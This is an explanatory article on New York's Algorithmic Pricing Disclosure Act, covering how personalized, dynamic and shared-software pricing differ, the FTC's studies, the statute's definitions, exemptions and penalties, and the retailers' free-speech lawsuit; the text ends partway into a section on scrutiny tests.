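# New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act and the laws that followed it

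## How sellers use personal data and software to set prices

Personalized pricing means setting a price for a particular shopper using data about that shopper, such as past purchases, location or browsing history. Critics call it "surveillance pricing". Since November 10, 2025, New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act (the Disclosure Act) has required sellers that do this by algorithm to display "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA" next to the price. Some later laws ban such prices. California, Connecticut and New York have also passed laws against a separate practice, in which competitors set their prices through shared software.

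People often use one name for several of these practices. Reuters' *Amidst uncertainty from FTC, states zero in on dynamic and algorithmic pricing* (2026), an overview of the New York law and similar proposals, treats "dynamic pricing" and "surveillance pricing" as synonyms. The two practices differ, and a law that covers one may not cover the other.

### Three practices

Dynamic pricing means that a price changes with conditions such as demand, time or stock. A ride home costs more just after midnight on New Year's Eve than it does the next afternoon, because more people want rides than there are drivers available. Uber and Lyft calculate fares from trip length, current supply and demand, and the wait for pickup, according to Microeconomic Insights' *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?*, a summary of research on ride-hailing. Fares can be higher in a busy neighborhood than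 a few streets away. If fares depend only on conditions like these, two people who request the same trip from the same corner at the same moment get the same fare.

Under personalized pricing, those two people can get different fares because the company knows different things about them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces consumer protection and competition law, gave the example of a grocery chain in its *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026). The chain charges a delivery customer more for milk because its data show several children in the household. Neither the chain's cost of supplying the milk nor demand in the area has changed, so the higher price comes only from the chain's new guess about this customer.

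A single price can be both dynamic and personalized. In another of the FTC's hypothetical cases, a ride-hailing company charges a user more because the user has no competitor's app installed. The company could add that surcharge to a fare that had already gone up with demand, and the rider would see only the total.

Algorithmic price-fixing doesn't require data about shoppers. Suppose the owners of two apartment buildings on the same street send their rents and vacancies to one software company, and both charge whatever rent the software recommends. Every applicant sees the same rent, but it may be higher than if the owners had set rents separately, because neither is trying to undercut the other.

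Personalized pricing involves one seller using shoppers' data to set the prices they see, while algorithmic price-fixing involves several sellers setting prices with the same software, so the legal remedies differ. The Disclosure Act requires a notice beside the price, which alerts shoppers that a seller has used their data and lets them look elsewhere. Such a notice would not help an apartment hunter whose data nobody used and who finds that the landlord across the street sets rents with the same software. That person has lost the benefit of competition between landlords, which antitrust law protects, and the statutes on shared pricing software belong to that tradition.

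Insurers and lenders have long set individual prices according to each customer's risk, and the FTC accepts that they must. The FTC also points out that federal credit law and many state insurance laws already require companies to explain an unfavorable individual decision, such as a higher price. The current dispute is about groceries, clothes, hotel rooms and rides, where people expect to see the same price as anyone else at the same place and time.

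### How a personalized price is made

The most detailed public account of the process comes from FTC staff (2025), who examined documents from companies that sell pricing and customer-profiling tools to other businesses. Many of the staff's examples are hypothetical illustrations of what the tools allow a seller to do, not reports of what a named store did.

The seller begins by collecting data. A retailer already has its own sales records, and a loyalty program may add an email address and a birthday. Cookies, small files that a website leaves in a visitor's browser, let the site recognize the same person later. Tracking code on the site can record the visitor's device type, language setting and approximate location. It can also record which product name the visitor highlighted with the mouse, how far down the page they scrolled, and how much of a video they watched before closing it. Retailers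 can add records from data brokers, reservation systems and review platforms.

Software then merges these records into a profile, ties it to a cookie or an email address, and sorts shoppers into groups or scores them. A score might estimate how loyal a customer is, how much they will spend with the retailer over the years, or how likely they are to buy within the next month. In one of the staff's illustrations, a car dealership labels someone a first-time buyer based on the models and financing options they viewed on a showroom kiosk. The dealership infers that this customer knows less about the options and uses that inference to choose which financing rates and trade-in discounts to promote.

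The seller uses the profile to estimate the shopper's willingness to pay, the highest price at which they would still buy. Nobody can observe that price directly, so the seller infers it from clues. A shopper who sorts results from the lowest price upward is probably trying to save money. One who picks fast delivery for infant formula may be a rushed parent who would accept a price a few dollars higher.

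A more systematic method is to experiment. *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (Dubé and Misra, 2022) describes a trial in which ZipRecruiter, an online job board, charged employers randomly assigned prices. The researchers applied machine learning to the results to calculate a price for each customer, then tested those prices in the field.

For each possible price, such a system predicts the chance that a customer with a given profile will buy, then multiplies that chance by the profit on a sale. If a product costs $4 to supply and a shopper has a 50 percent chance of buying it at $10, that price earns an average profit of $3. If the same shopper has an 80 percent chance of buying at $8, the lower price earns $3.20, so the software picks $8. A shopper with a different profile has different chances of buying and may get a different price.

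Sellers can charge shoppers different amounts without changing the listed price by sending coupons only to some of them. FTC staff describe a pharmacy that leaves regular customers out of a promotion on over-the-counter medicines because it infers they will buy anyway, and sends discount codes to occasional customers who may stop shopping there. The regulars then pay more for the same medicine. Sellers can also leave prices alone and change the order of search results. A shopper whom the software has profiled as a new parent, for example, might see the more expensive baby thermometers first.

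Some of these tools set one price for a group of stores, based on total sales of a product such as eggs, rather than a price for each shopper. Others fall between group and individual pricing, as when an office-supplies retailer prices each store against its nearest competitor and then shows website visitors the prices of the store that seems closest to them. Depending on the tool, sellers can receive price recommendations monthly or every minute.

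### Who gains

Price discrimination is economists' term for charging buyers different prices for the same product. Whether it helps or harms shoppers depends on what the seller would have charged otherwise, as two examples show. In both, there are one seller and two shoppers, the product costs $4 to supply, and each shopper will buy at any price up to what the product is worth to them.

In the first example the product is worth $10 to one shopper and $6 to the other. If the seller must choose a single price, $10 brings one sale and a profit of $6. A price of $6 brings two sales at $2 profit each, or $4 in all. The seller therefore charges $10 and the second shopper goes without. Now let the seller offer that shopper a personal price of $5. The first shopper pays $10 as before. The second gets for $5 something worth $6 to them, and the seller makes an extra dollar. Nobody is worse off. (A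 seller that knew the $6 figure for certain could ask for all of it, and then the second shopper would have the product but no gain from the purchase.)

In the second example, the product is worth $10 to the first shopper and $8 to the second. A single price of $10 still yields a profit of $6, but a price of $8 now yields $4 from each shopper, or $8 in total, so the seller charges $8. Personal prices of $10 and $8 would move $2 from the first shopper to the seller without producing an additional sale.

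| Worth to the two shoppers | Prices | Units sold | Seller's profit | Shoppers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 and $6 | $10 for everyone | 1 | $6 | $0 |
| $10 and $6 | $10 and $5 | 2 | $7 | $1 |
| $10 and $8 | $8 for everyone | 2 | $8 | $2 |
| $10 and $8 | $10 and $8 | 2 | $10 | $0 |

Economists call the shoppers' gain in the last column consumer surplus, the difference between what a purchase is worth to buyers and what they pay. The effect of personalized pricing in these examples depends on whether the second shopper values the product at more or less than $7. If the value is less than $7, a seller with a single price makes more profit by ignoring that shopper, and a personal price can bring them into the market. If it is more than $7, the single price is already low enough for both shoppers, and personalization raises the price for the one willing to pay more.

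*Personalised Pricing* (2025), a review of the research, states the same condition in general terms. Price discrimination can make society as a whole better off only if it significantly increases total output by serving people who previously went without. Even then, buyers who care less about price will often pay more than before. The review also explains that finer data tend to favor sellers because dividing shoppers into smaller, more uniform groups lets a seller set each group's price closer to the most its members would pay.

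Higher sales alone do not prove that shoppers have gained. *Price Discrimination and Revealed Consumer Welfare* (2026) shows how much an outsider can infer from prices and quantities without knowing anything else about demand. Suppose a seller with no supply cost charges everyone 1 and sells 1 unit in total, then splits its customers into two groups. The first group now pays 0.8 and buys 0.7 units, while the second pays 1.2 and buys 0.4. The second group now brings in 0.48, so it bought at most 0.48 units at the old price; otherwise the seller would have earned more by still charging it 1. The first group therefore bought at least 0.52 units and saves 0.2 on each, a gain of at least 0.104. The second group loses at most 0.0875, so consumers as a whole gain at least a little. If the higher price were 2.4 instead of 1.2, with the same 0.4 units sold, consumers as a whole would certainly lose,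 even though total sales would still rise from 1 unit to 1.1.

The effects also appear mixed in field data. In the ZipRecruiter study, Dubé and Misra found that the firm had been charging too little to maximize profit and could raise profit by 55 percent with a better single price. Personal prices raised expected profit by a further 19 percent. Total consumer surplus fell even though more than 60 percent of customers benefited, since a minority who pay much more can lose more in total than a majority gains from modest reductions.

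In *Personalized Pricing and the Value of Time*, Buchholz, Doval and colleagues (2025) studied a ride platform where drivers bid for trips and riders chose between offers with different fares and waits. They estimated how much each rider would pay to wait less. If the platform used those estimates to set prices, they calculated, consumer surplus would fall by 2.5 percent, while the combined gains of riders, drivers and platform would rise by 5.2 percent. They also modeled a form of dynamic pricing that uses drivers' waiting times and ignores riders' data. Under it, the platform would keep a significant part of the extra profit from personalized pricing, and riders would gain.

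The shopper who values the product at $10 will not pay $10 if a rival sells it for $8, and the FTC expects this kind of competition to limit personalized prices in the vast majority of circumstances. But the agency also cites a 2024 study by the economists Andrew Rhodes and Jidong Zhou, which found that consumers can do worse when only some companies can personalize prices than when all or none can. Based on the limited research, the FTC believes that personalized pricing probably raises profits, that some consumers gain while others lose, and that consumers become less likely to benefit as the methods improve.

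### How common the practice is

Public evidence on how many sellers personalize their prices is limited, partly because an outsider can see two shoppers get different prices but usually cannot see why. The cause might be a personal profile, the nearest store, a change in stock or chance. *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* (James, 2026) reports that Consumer Reports and two partner groups tested the grocery delivery service Instacart and documented different prices for identical items, but could not establish that personal data caused the differences. Sellers' own systems would show the cause, but few bodies can compel sellers to open them.

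Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the FTC order companies to answer questions for a market study, even when it has no particular violation in mind. In July 2024 it sent such orders to eight firms: Mastercard, JPMorgan Chase, Accenture, McKinsey, Revionics, Bloomreach, PROS and Task Software, according to PPC Land's *Retailers face FTC enforcement over undisclosed personalized pricing* (2026). All eight were intermediaries that supply pricing tools or advice. The agency did not question the stores and airlines that use their services.

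FTC staff released their first findings in January 2025, based on documents from all eight firms except JPMorgan Chase and Task Software. The intermediaries together had at least 250 clients, including grocery chains, clothing and home-goods retailers, convenience stores, car rental companies, online casinos and sports-betting firms. Several intermediaries claimed that clients' revenue would grow by 2 to 5 percent, and several claimed that profit margins would rise by 1 to 4 percent.

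Some of the 250 clients sell only to other businesses, and some of the tools set prices by store or use personal data only for advertising, so 250 is not a count of sellers with personalized prices. A few of the intermediaries disputed that anyone used their products to set individual prices. The revenue figures come from the intermediaries' own documents and marketing, and FTC staff did not measure what any shopper paid. The staff wrote that their work on the effect on prices was "still underway".

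The FTC's commissioners voted 3–2 to let staff publish the findings, the agency announced at the time. Ferguson (2025) objected in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that the majority was rushing out "hypothetical use cases rather than robust factual findings" days before a change of president. The law firm BCLP also described the use cases as solely hypothetical in a note to clients, *Will This Be on the Exam?* (2025). The criticism is sound on prevalence. The staff had shown that the tools exist and have buyers, but their findings don't allow an estimate of how many prices depend on personal data.

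Smalley (2026) reports in *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay* that Ferguson became chairman of the FTC soon afterward, closed the study and said he would not release its full findings. He later took up the subject himself. In August 2026 the agency published its proposed policy statement, writing that the extent of personalized pricing "is not well understood". The FTC acknowledged that Congress has given it no general power to ban the practice. It proposed instead to treat undisclosed personalization as a likely violation of the federal prohibition on unfair or deceptive practices when shoppers reasonably expect everyone to be offered the same price. An adequate disclosure would state that the price is personalized, the basis for it and the types of data used. The statement is not binding, and the FTC would still have to prove a violation of existing law in any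 lawsuit.

On October 28, 2026, the FTC (2026) opened a second study, this time of companies that set prices themselves. Smalley reports that in announcing it, the agency said it had "learned nothing about actual pricing decisions" from the earlier study. The FTC sent orders to the airlines Delta, United and JetBlue, the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft, the delivery services DoorDash and Instacart, and the retailers Walmart and Target. It wants to know whether they charge people different prices for the same product or service, and whether any differences result from loyalty-program membership or an analysis of personal data. The companies must document the inputs, tools and procedures they use to set prices. The ride-hailing and delivery services must do the same for driver pay, because the FTC suspects that offers to a driver may depend on phone usage or on the pay the driver has accepted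 before.

Such an order requests information and does not imply a finding that a company broke the law. Several of the nine companies have publicly denied personalizing prices. Instacart has said that it does not use personal, demographic or behavioral data to set online item prices, as James reports. Wenk (2026), in *FTC orders companies including Delta to turn over data on personalized pricing*, collected statements from Delta, Walmart and Target. Delta, which Democratic senators questioned in 2025 about its use of AI to set fares, repeated an earlier statement that it has never used, tested or planned any fare that targets customers with individual offers based on personal data. Walmart's chief executive wrote that income, shopping history and urgency do not change its prices. Target's denial is narrower because it only rules out using personal information "to raise prices" based on a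 shopper's identity, home address or time of visit. That leaves room for personal discounts, which also result in customers paying different prices for the same product.

Each company has 45 days to reply after receiving its order, so the first replies are due in mid-December 2026. The FTC can ask a federal court to enforce the orders. It has not announced when it will release its findings.

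## What the New York disclosure law requires

The Disclosure Act allows a seller to charge every shopper a different price as long as it shows the notice with each price. The law firm Goodwin, in *New York Enacts Legislation Requiring the Disclosure of Algorithmic Pricing* (2025), described it as the first state law of its kind. The act is section 349-a of New York's General Business Law. Its full two-page text appears in the appendix to *Brief and Special Appendix for Plaintiff-Appellant* (2026), filed by the National Retail Federation, the retailers' trade association that challenged the law in court.

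### From budget bill to enforcement

Governor Kathy Hochul's January 2025 budget proposal contained the first version of the law. The budget bill entered the Senate on January 22, according to LegiPlex's legislative tracker record, *New York Senate Bill S03008* (2025). The pricing requirement was Part X of the bill, between new rules on automatic renewals and a licensing scheme for buy-now-pay-later lenders. The law passed on May 7 and Hochul signed it on May 9, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline, *Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act*.

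Judge Jed Rakoff wrote in his opinion on the retailers' challenge that the Act "does not have an extensive legislative history". Its purpose, stated in one sentence of a budget memorandum, was to make consumers more aware of sellers whose prices depend on "personalized consumer data". Courts will have little else to consult where the Act's wording is unclear.

The Act was due to take effect on July 8, 2025, 60 days after it was signed. On July 2 the National Retail Federation sued, arguing that the notice violated its members' freedom of speech. Attorney General Letitia James agreed not to enforce the Act until 30 days after the court ruled, and not to pursue violations from before that date. The court ordered the pause on July 14, as Loeb & Loeb reported in *NY Delays Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Enforcement as Lawsuit Proceeds* (2025).

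Rakoff dismissed the suit on October 8. The 30 days ended on Friday, November 7, and the attorney general announced that the Act had taken effect on Monday, November 10, according to *New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Law Takes Effect* (Singer, Chun and colleagues, 2025). The annotated code still gives July 8 as the effective date, but the November date matters more for sellers because the attorney general promised not to pursue anything that happened during the pause.

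### Which sellers and which prices

The Act applies to any person or organization that is based in New York or does business there, though it does not define "doing business". It sets no minimum revenue or number of customers, so a one-person online shop has the same duty as a national chain.

The shopper must be a natural person buying for personal, family or household use, so a wholesaler that quotes a personalized price to a restaurant doesn't have to show the notice. The shopper must also be "in New York", but the text leaves open whether that means living there or being there at the time. It is therefore unclear whether the law covers a Buffalo resident who shops by phone from Toronto.

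A seller must show the notice when it sets the price of a specific product or service by "personalized algorithmic pricing" and uses data specific to a consumer to present that price to them. The statute defines this kind of pricing as "dynamic pricing set by an algorithm that uses personal data" and separately defines each part of that phrase.

The Act defines dynamic pricing as "pricing that fluctuates dependent on conditions" but doesn't list the conditions. These would ordinarily be demand, time or stock, but the wording is broad enough to include facts about the shopper, such as how long ago they last bought something. A seller might still object that a price doesn't fluctuate if it is always $10 for one customer and always $12 for another. That reading would exclude some of the clearest cases of personalized pricing. Rakoff read the Act more broadly, treating the retailers' targeted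 promotions as practices that the notice accurately describes.

The law defines an algorithm as an automated computational process that follows "a set of rules to define a sequence of operations". A line of code that takes 10 percent off for anyone who has not ordered in 90 days meets this definition, even though it uses no machine learning or other form of AI. The definition excludes a discount that a shopkeeper personally decides to give a regular customer, because that decision is not automated.

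The Act defines personal data as data that identify a particular consumer or device, or that "could reasonably be linked, directly or indirectly," with one. The data need not be sensitive or include a name. The New York Attorney General's *Defendant’s Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Plaintiff’s Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025) cites a 2019 news report about Target's app, which listed a television at $499 and raised the price to $599 when the customer pulled into a store's parking lot. A phone's location is personal data even if the app's data don't identify the owner.

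The retailers read the definition just as broadly, and its breadth was one of their objections. The National Retail Federation's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) lists purchase history, the items in an online shopping cart and ZIP codes among the data its members use to set prices. In a later brief, the federation gave the example of a department store that clears its stock of a shoe by offering a discount to customers who put the shoe in their cart but did not buy it. The discount is based on data about each customer's cart, so the discounted price needs the notice.

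The requirement that the seller use data "specific to such consumer" probably excludes some prices. Suppose a supermarket feeds millions of loyalty-card records into a forecasting model and then sets one price for eggs for everyone. The algorithm has used personal data, but the price a shopper sees depends no more on their own data than on anyone else's. The supermarket probably doesn't have to show the notice, though the text isn't quite conclusive because the shopper's own purchases may be among the records. Price tests are also hard to classify, because software may assign prices at random and use an account or device only to keep each shopper in the same group.

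Nothing in these definitions depends on whether the shopper pays more than other people. A discount counts in the same way as a surcharge.

### The notice and where it goes

A shopper who reads the required sentence, "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA", learns that the seller used their data, but not which data, whether the price is higher or lower as a result, or what anyone else would pay. Under its proposed policy statement, the FTC would expect more detail.

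Sellers can add their own explanation, for instance that the shopper is getting a discount. The New York Attorney General told the court that sellers could clear up any confusion the notice might cause by adding such information, and that the state did not have to let them change the required wording.

The notice must accompany "every advertisement, display, image, offer or announcement of a price" that requires one, in the same medium as the price, on or near it, and at the same time. A paragraph in a privacy policy or a notice that first appears at checkout would not satisfy the rule if the shopper had already seen the personalized price on the product page. The National Retail Federation expects its members to need the notice in search results, on pages of suggested products, in the shopping cart and in advertisements on other companies' websites.

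The lettering must be easy for the average consumer to see and understand, but the Act sets no typeface or size. The New York Attorney General contrasted this with cigarette package warnings, which must follow format rules. Rakoff agreed that any font or format is acceptable if the notice is easily visible.

It is still unclear how the notice must appear in some cases. A page of search results may show a shopper 40 personalized prices, and a single banner at the top is near only the first few. Repeating the notice beside each price is safer, because its wording refers to "this price" and the rule applies to every display of a price. For a price quoted aloud by a voice assistant, the same-medium rule suggests a spoken notice, but the requirement of visible lettering implies a written one.

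### Exemptions

The Act exempts anyone subject to New York's insurance law. This wording covers the whole company, not only its insurance prices, so a phone shop licensed to sell device insurance could argue that it is subject to the insurance law and need not label its phone prices. A court might well reject that argument because it would let a small sideline exempt an entire store, but the text does not limit the exemption to insurance.

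The exemption for financial institutions and their affiliates under federal law applies only "to the extent" that they are subject to Title V of the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which governs how financial companies handle customers' private information. A retailer that shares an owner with a bank should therefore still have to label personalized prices for clothes or furniture. A separate exemption for financial institutions as New York's Financial Services Law defines them has no similar limit.

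The New York Attorney General explained that the Act exempts insurers and financial institutions because federal and state law already regulate them heavily and require disclosures from them. However, the exemption covers some of the businesses with the longest experience of individual pricing.

The Act also exempts a price offered to an existing subscriber if it is lower than the price in the subscription agreement for the same product or service. The attorney general's explanation is that a seller who charges less than the agreed price is not using personal data to charge more. The same could be true of a coupon sent to a shopper without a subscription, but the Act has no exemption for coupons.

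The provision on ride-hailing narrows the definition of personal data instead of exempting a company. Location data do not count as personal data when a taxi, other for-hire vehicle or ride-hailing vehicle uses them "solely to calculate the fare based on mileage and trip duration". The attorney general's reason is that passengers already know they are paying for the distance between pickup and drop-off. A ride-hailing company that uses any other personal data to set a fare must still show the notice.

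The Act has no provision for deliveries equivalent to the one for ride-hailing. If software sets a delivery fee based on the distance to the customer's home, it uses an address that identifies the customer, and the fee changes with that address. Read literally, the Act requires a notice beside that fee. The legislature probably did not have such fees in mind, but the ride-hailing provision makes the literal reading harder to dismiss, since lawmakers evidently thought that a fare based on distance would need the notice without a special rule.

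### Protected-class data and private lawsuits

As enacted, the Disclosure Act imposes one duty, to show the notice, and only the attorney general can enforce it. It does not ban prices based on protected-class data (information about characteristics such as ethnicity, age, sex or disability) or let individuals sue, though commentators disagree on both points. The law firm Bond, Schoeneck & King, in *New York’s Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act Imposes New Disclosure Requirements on Businesses* (2026), also found no private right of action, and Rakoff described the Act as enforceable only by the attorney general.

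The confusion probably comes from earlier versions. According to a chart of the budget negotiations by the Business Council of New York State (2025), a business lobby, Hochul's draft prohibited prices based on protected-class data and gave private parties the right to sue. The Senate kept the prohibition, with exceptions, and wanted the law to exempt promotional offers and loyalty benefits. The Assembly left the pricing part out of its version of the budget. The final text kept the notice requirement but dropped the prohibition and the right to sue.

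Separate bills outside the budget added to the confusion. The New York State Assembly's *Preventing Algorithmic Pricing Discrimination Act* (2025) used the same notice word for word and the same section number, 349-a. The New York State Senate's *Preventing Algorithmic Pricing Discrimination Act* (2025) was nearly identical to the Assembly bill. Rakoff called the Senate bill "substantially similar" to the enacted law, which is true of the notice but not of several other provisions.

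| Subject | Enacted § 349-a | Separate Assembly and Senate bills |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Required beside the price | Same sentence, beside the price |
| Seller's knowledge | No requirement | Seller must act "knowingly" |
| Promotions and loyalty benefits | No exemption | Outside the bills |
| Location data | Personal data, except for some ride fares | Outside the bills |
| Protected-class data | No specific rule | Ban on using them to charge different prices |
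| Lawsuits by individuals | No right to sue | Right to sue over the protected-class ban |

Even under those bills, individuals could have sued only over the use of protected-class data, and enforcing the notice requirement would still have been up to the attorney general.

Section 349-a does not ban discriminatory prices, but the Act preserves any other civil or criminal liability a seller may have, so civil rights law applies as it did before. A seller that uses a shopper's age or ethnicity in a pricing algorithm must also show the notice, because both are personal data.

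In December 2025 Senator May, who sponsored the earlier Senate bill, introduced *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2025). It proposed adding a private right of action to § 349-a, which had none.

### Five prices

Suppose a pharmacy's software identifies a loyalty-program member who buys allergy tablets every spring and sends her a coupon for $2 off. The pharmacy has to show the notice because it used her purchase history to set her price, and the legislature did not adopt the exclusion for loyalty benefits that the Senate wanted.

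It is less certain whether the law requires a notice when every member gets the same $2 off. A printed shelf tag with one price for members and another for everyone else probably needs no notice, because it uses no particular shopper's data. But the pharmacy's app may check a customer's account before showing the member price. Membership is information linked to a specific person, so on a literal reading of the law, the price in the app needs a notice.

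If a booking site offers the same room on the same night for $180 to a shopper whose account has a Manhattan ZIP code and for $165 to one from Albany, it should show the notice to both shoppers, even the one offered the lower price. The site might argue that a ZIP code identifies nobody because thousands of people share it, but the definition of personal data includes data that can be linked to a person indirectly, and the site took the code from an individual's account. The special rule for ride fares supports this reading, because it would be unnecessary if location data were not otherwise personal data.

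Personalized prices based on ZIP codes can also put a protected group at a disadvantage without using protected-class data directly. The New York Attorney General cited a 2015 ProPublica investigation, which found that customers in a Queens ZIP code with a 70.5 percent Asian population were quoted the highest price for an online SAT tutoring package. The Act would require a notice beside such a price but would not itself prohibit it.

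Suppose a hotel's software raises all its rates by 30 percent when only a few rooms are left for a holiday weekend. Every shopper who looks at that moment sees the same rate, and the software uses no data about any of them. An algorithm sets these dynamic prices, but they are not personalized, so the hotel does not need the notice.

A ride-hailing app that uses a passenger's pickup and drop-off points to calculate a fare from the trip's distance and duration does not need to show the notice, because the special rule covers that location data. If the company adds a surcharge because the passenger has no competing app installed, as in the FTC's hypothetical case, it has used other data about the passenger's phone and must show the notice.

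The law is difficult to apply to surge pricing in a single neighborhood. The app needs the pickup point to tell whether the passenger is in a high-demand area, so it no longer uses location "solely" to calculate mileage and duration. On that reading, an ordinary surge fare requires the notice even if everyone on the same corner pays the same. The company could reply that the pickup point is part of the trip ordered, not information about the passenger. That argument fits the law's purpose better, but the word "solely" weighs against it.

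**A discount for an existing subscriber.** A streaming service charges $15 a month. Its software predicts that a subscriber is about to cancel and offers her the same plan for $10. The service used her data, but it doesn't have to show the notice because she has an existing agreement and the new price is below the one in it.

The exemption would not apply if the service used the same data to raise her price to $17, or sent the $10 offer to someone who had already canceled. It is also doubtful that the exemption would cover a discount on a more expensive plan, which may not be the "same" service as the one in her agreement. The agreement for a paid grocery membership sets the membership fee but usually not the price of cereal, so a personalized discount on cereal probably falls outside the exemption.

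### Warning letters, penalties and complaints

If the attorney general has reason to believe that a seller is violating § 349-a, she must send a cease-and-desist letter before going to court. The letter must identify the alleged violations, the steps that would cure them and a deadline. The Act lets her decide how long the deadline is. She may act on a consumer's report, among other grounds.

If the seller is still violating the Act after the deadline, the attorney general can ask a court for an injunction, after giving the seller at least five days' notice. She doesn't have to prove that anyone was harmed. The court may also impose a civil penalty of up to $1,000 for each violation. A seller that adds the notice in time in effect avoids any penalty under this section for its earlier prices. If a seller misses the deadline, the penalty provision doesn't specify whether the court may count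 violations from before the letter.

The maximum penalty also depends on what counts as one violation. The Act does not define this, as the law firm Duane Morris pointed out in *New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act Is in Effect*. If a retailer shows 10,000 New York shoppers personalized prices for the same 50 products, once each and without the notice, the Act does not specify whether to count violations by product, by shopper or by each price shown.

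| What counts as one violation | Number of violations | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each display of a price | 500,000 | $500 million |
| Each shopper | 10,000 | $10 million |
| Each product | 50 | $50,000 |
| The pricing system as a whole | 1 | $1,000 |

The text best supports counting each display as a separate violation, since the seller must put a notice with every one. But $1,000 is the maximum, and the Act sets no minimum, so a court can impose a much smaller penalty or none. Senator May's December 2025 bill would have treated each use of personalized pricing as a separate violation when calculating damages in private lawsuits. The current section has no such rule for penalties.

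Other remedies remain available, as the law firm Fenwick noted in *Surveillance Pricing Under Scrutiny*. A shopper who believes a seller actively misled them about a price might, for example, sue under § 349, New York's general ban on deceptive business practices. They would have to prove deception and injury, and could not rely on the missing notice alone.

Violations are hard to detect. The separate bills expressly authorized the attorney general to issue subpoenas in these cases, but the enacted section does not. To examine a seller's pricing software, she therefore has to use investigative powers from other laws or persuade the seller to cooperate.

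On November 5, 2025, five days before the Act took effect, the attorney general's office issued a consumer alert, according to the law firm Jones Day in *New York's Novel Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Law Takes Effect* (2025). In the alert, the office encouraged New Yorkers to report companies that use algorithmic pricing without disclosing it, according to Insurance Journal's *New York Law Requiring Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Goes Into Effect* (2025). Newsday reported that the attorney general suggested shoppers compare their online prices with other people's, look for discounts in an app that other customers don't get, and watch for a price that changes after they have shopped for a product. People can file complaints through a form on her office's website.

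Those signs can justify a closer look, but none of them establishes a violation, since prices can differ for reasons other than personal data.

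## The retailers' free-speech challenge

The National Retail Federation is still asking the courts to strike down § 349-a. Its lawsuit, *National Retail Federation v. James*, relies on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. The federation argues that New York is free to criticize pricing algorithms itself but can't make retailers do so beside their own prices.

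With its complaint of July 2, 2025, the federation requested a preliminary injunction to suspend the Act while the case continued. The attorney general opposed the request and moved to dismiss the case, arguing that the complaint did not describe a violation of the Constitution even if its factual claims were true. Judge Jed Rakoff, of the federal trial court in Manhattan, heard argument on September 10. On October 8 he dismissed the case "with prejudice", which barred the federation from filing a revised complaint, and denied the injunction as moot. The federation reprinted his opinion in the appendix to its appeal brief, and The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, published long excerpts in *N.Y. Federal Court Upholds "Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act"*.

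On October 31 the federation appealed (No. 25-2818) to the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont. Its brief is dated January 6, 2026, and two outside groups backed it a week later. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, filed its *Brief of Amicus Curiae Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026). The Washington Legal Foundation, a legal advocacy group, summarized its own brief in *WLF Asks Second Circuit to Strike Down Algorithm-Phobic New York Disclaimer Law* (2026). The state responded on February 10 with the New York Attorney General's *Brief for Appellee* (2026). EPIC, a privacy organization, then supported the state in its *Brief of the Electronic Privacy Information Center as Amicus Curiae* (2026).

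### The harm the retailers describe

The National Retail Federation, whose members range from family businesses to department stores and large online retailers, says they use pricing algorithms mostly to deliver discounts. A bookstore might search its sales records for customers who like political thrillers and offer them a special price on a bundle of new ones. Other retailers give discounts to first-time visitors or to people who have looked at several products from the same brand. The federation compares this to a coffee shop's loyalty card that makes every tenth cup free, except that software applies the discounts and can do so for millions of customers.

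The federation predicts that the notice will make shoppers wrongly believe that the retailer used sensitive information, such as their income or health, and that it did so to charge them more. It expects some of them to leave without buying. It also says that retailers will have to give up space on their pages and develop technology to detect which visitors are in New York.

Four small members gave sworn statements: 3 Moms Organics, which sells bug spray; Grill Sergeant, which sells grilling tools; AmeriBag, which sells backpacks; and Logic Product Group, which sells hair and bath products. Three stated that they had never used customers' data to raise a price and never would. Grill Sergeant stated that its software and the platforms it sells on don't let it do so. The statements are direct evidence about these four companies, but they don't show how larger members set their prices. They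 are even weaker evidence of how shoppers will react, because the companies made them before the Act took effect and could only describe what they feared customers might think. Rakoff dismissed those fears as speculation.

The federation also cites research to argue that algorithms lower prices overall. One study found that dynamic pricing of airline tickets produced greater total welfare than uniform prices. Another found that a pricing algorithm for restaurant deliveries reduced prices on average. Both studies concern dynamic pricing, and the complaint itself describes such research as covering algorithms that use "data on market conditions". Using that data alone would not trigger the notice. A 2018 background note for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is more relevant because it concerns personalized pricing, which it describes as typically pro-competitive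 and often good for consumers.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also cites a US government submission to the OECD from the same year, which reached a similar conclusion. It points as well to a study of about 50,000 grocery products by Britain's competition regulator, which found that loyalty schemes offered genuine savings on the overwhelming majority. But a loyalty price can be the same for every member, and direct evidence on personalized prices is less favorable. In the ZipRecruiter trial, consumers as a group lost, even though most customers gained.

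It is plausible that many personalized prices are discounts, but the federation has not shown that shoppers as a whole pay less because of them. Rakoff thought the point mattered little. He noted that a promotion offered only to some customers is itself a form of price discrimination, and that even if average prices fell, shoppers could still have an interest in knowing how the seller had set theirs.

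### Two tests

How strictly courts review a law about speech depends on the kind of speech. Under strict scrutiny, the government must prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Commercial speech, such as advertisements and price offers, usually gets less protection. Courts ordinarily apply intermediate scrutiny to laws that restrict it, using the test the Supreme Court set out in *Central Hudson* (1980). Under that test, the state must identify a substantial interest and show that the law directly advances it without regulating more speech than necessary.

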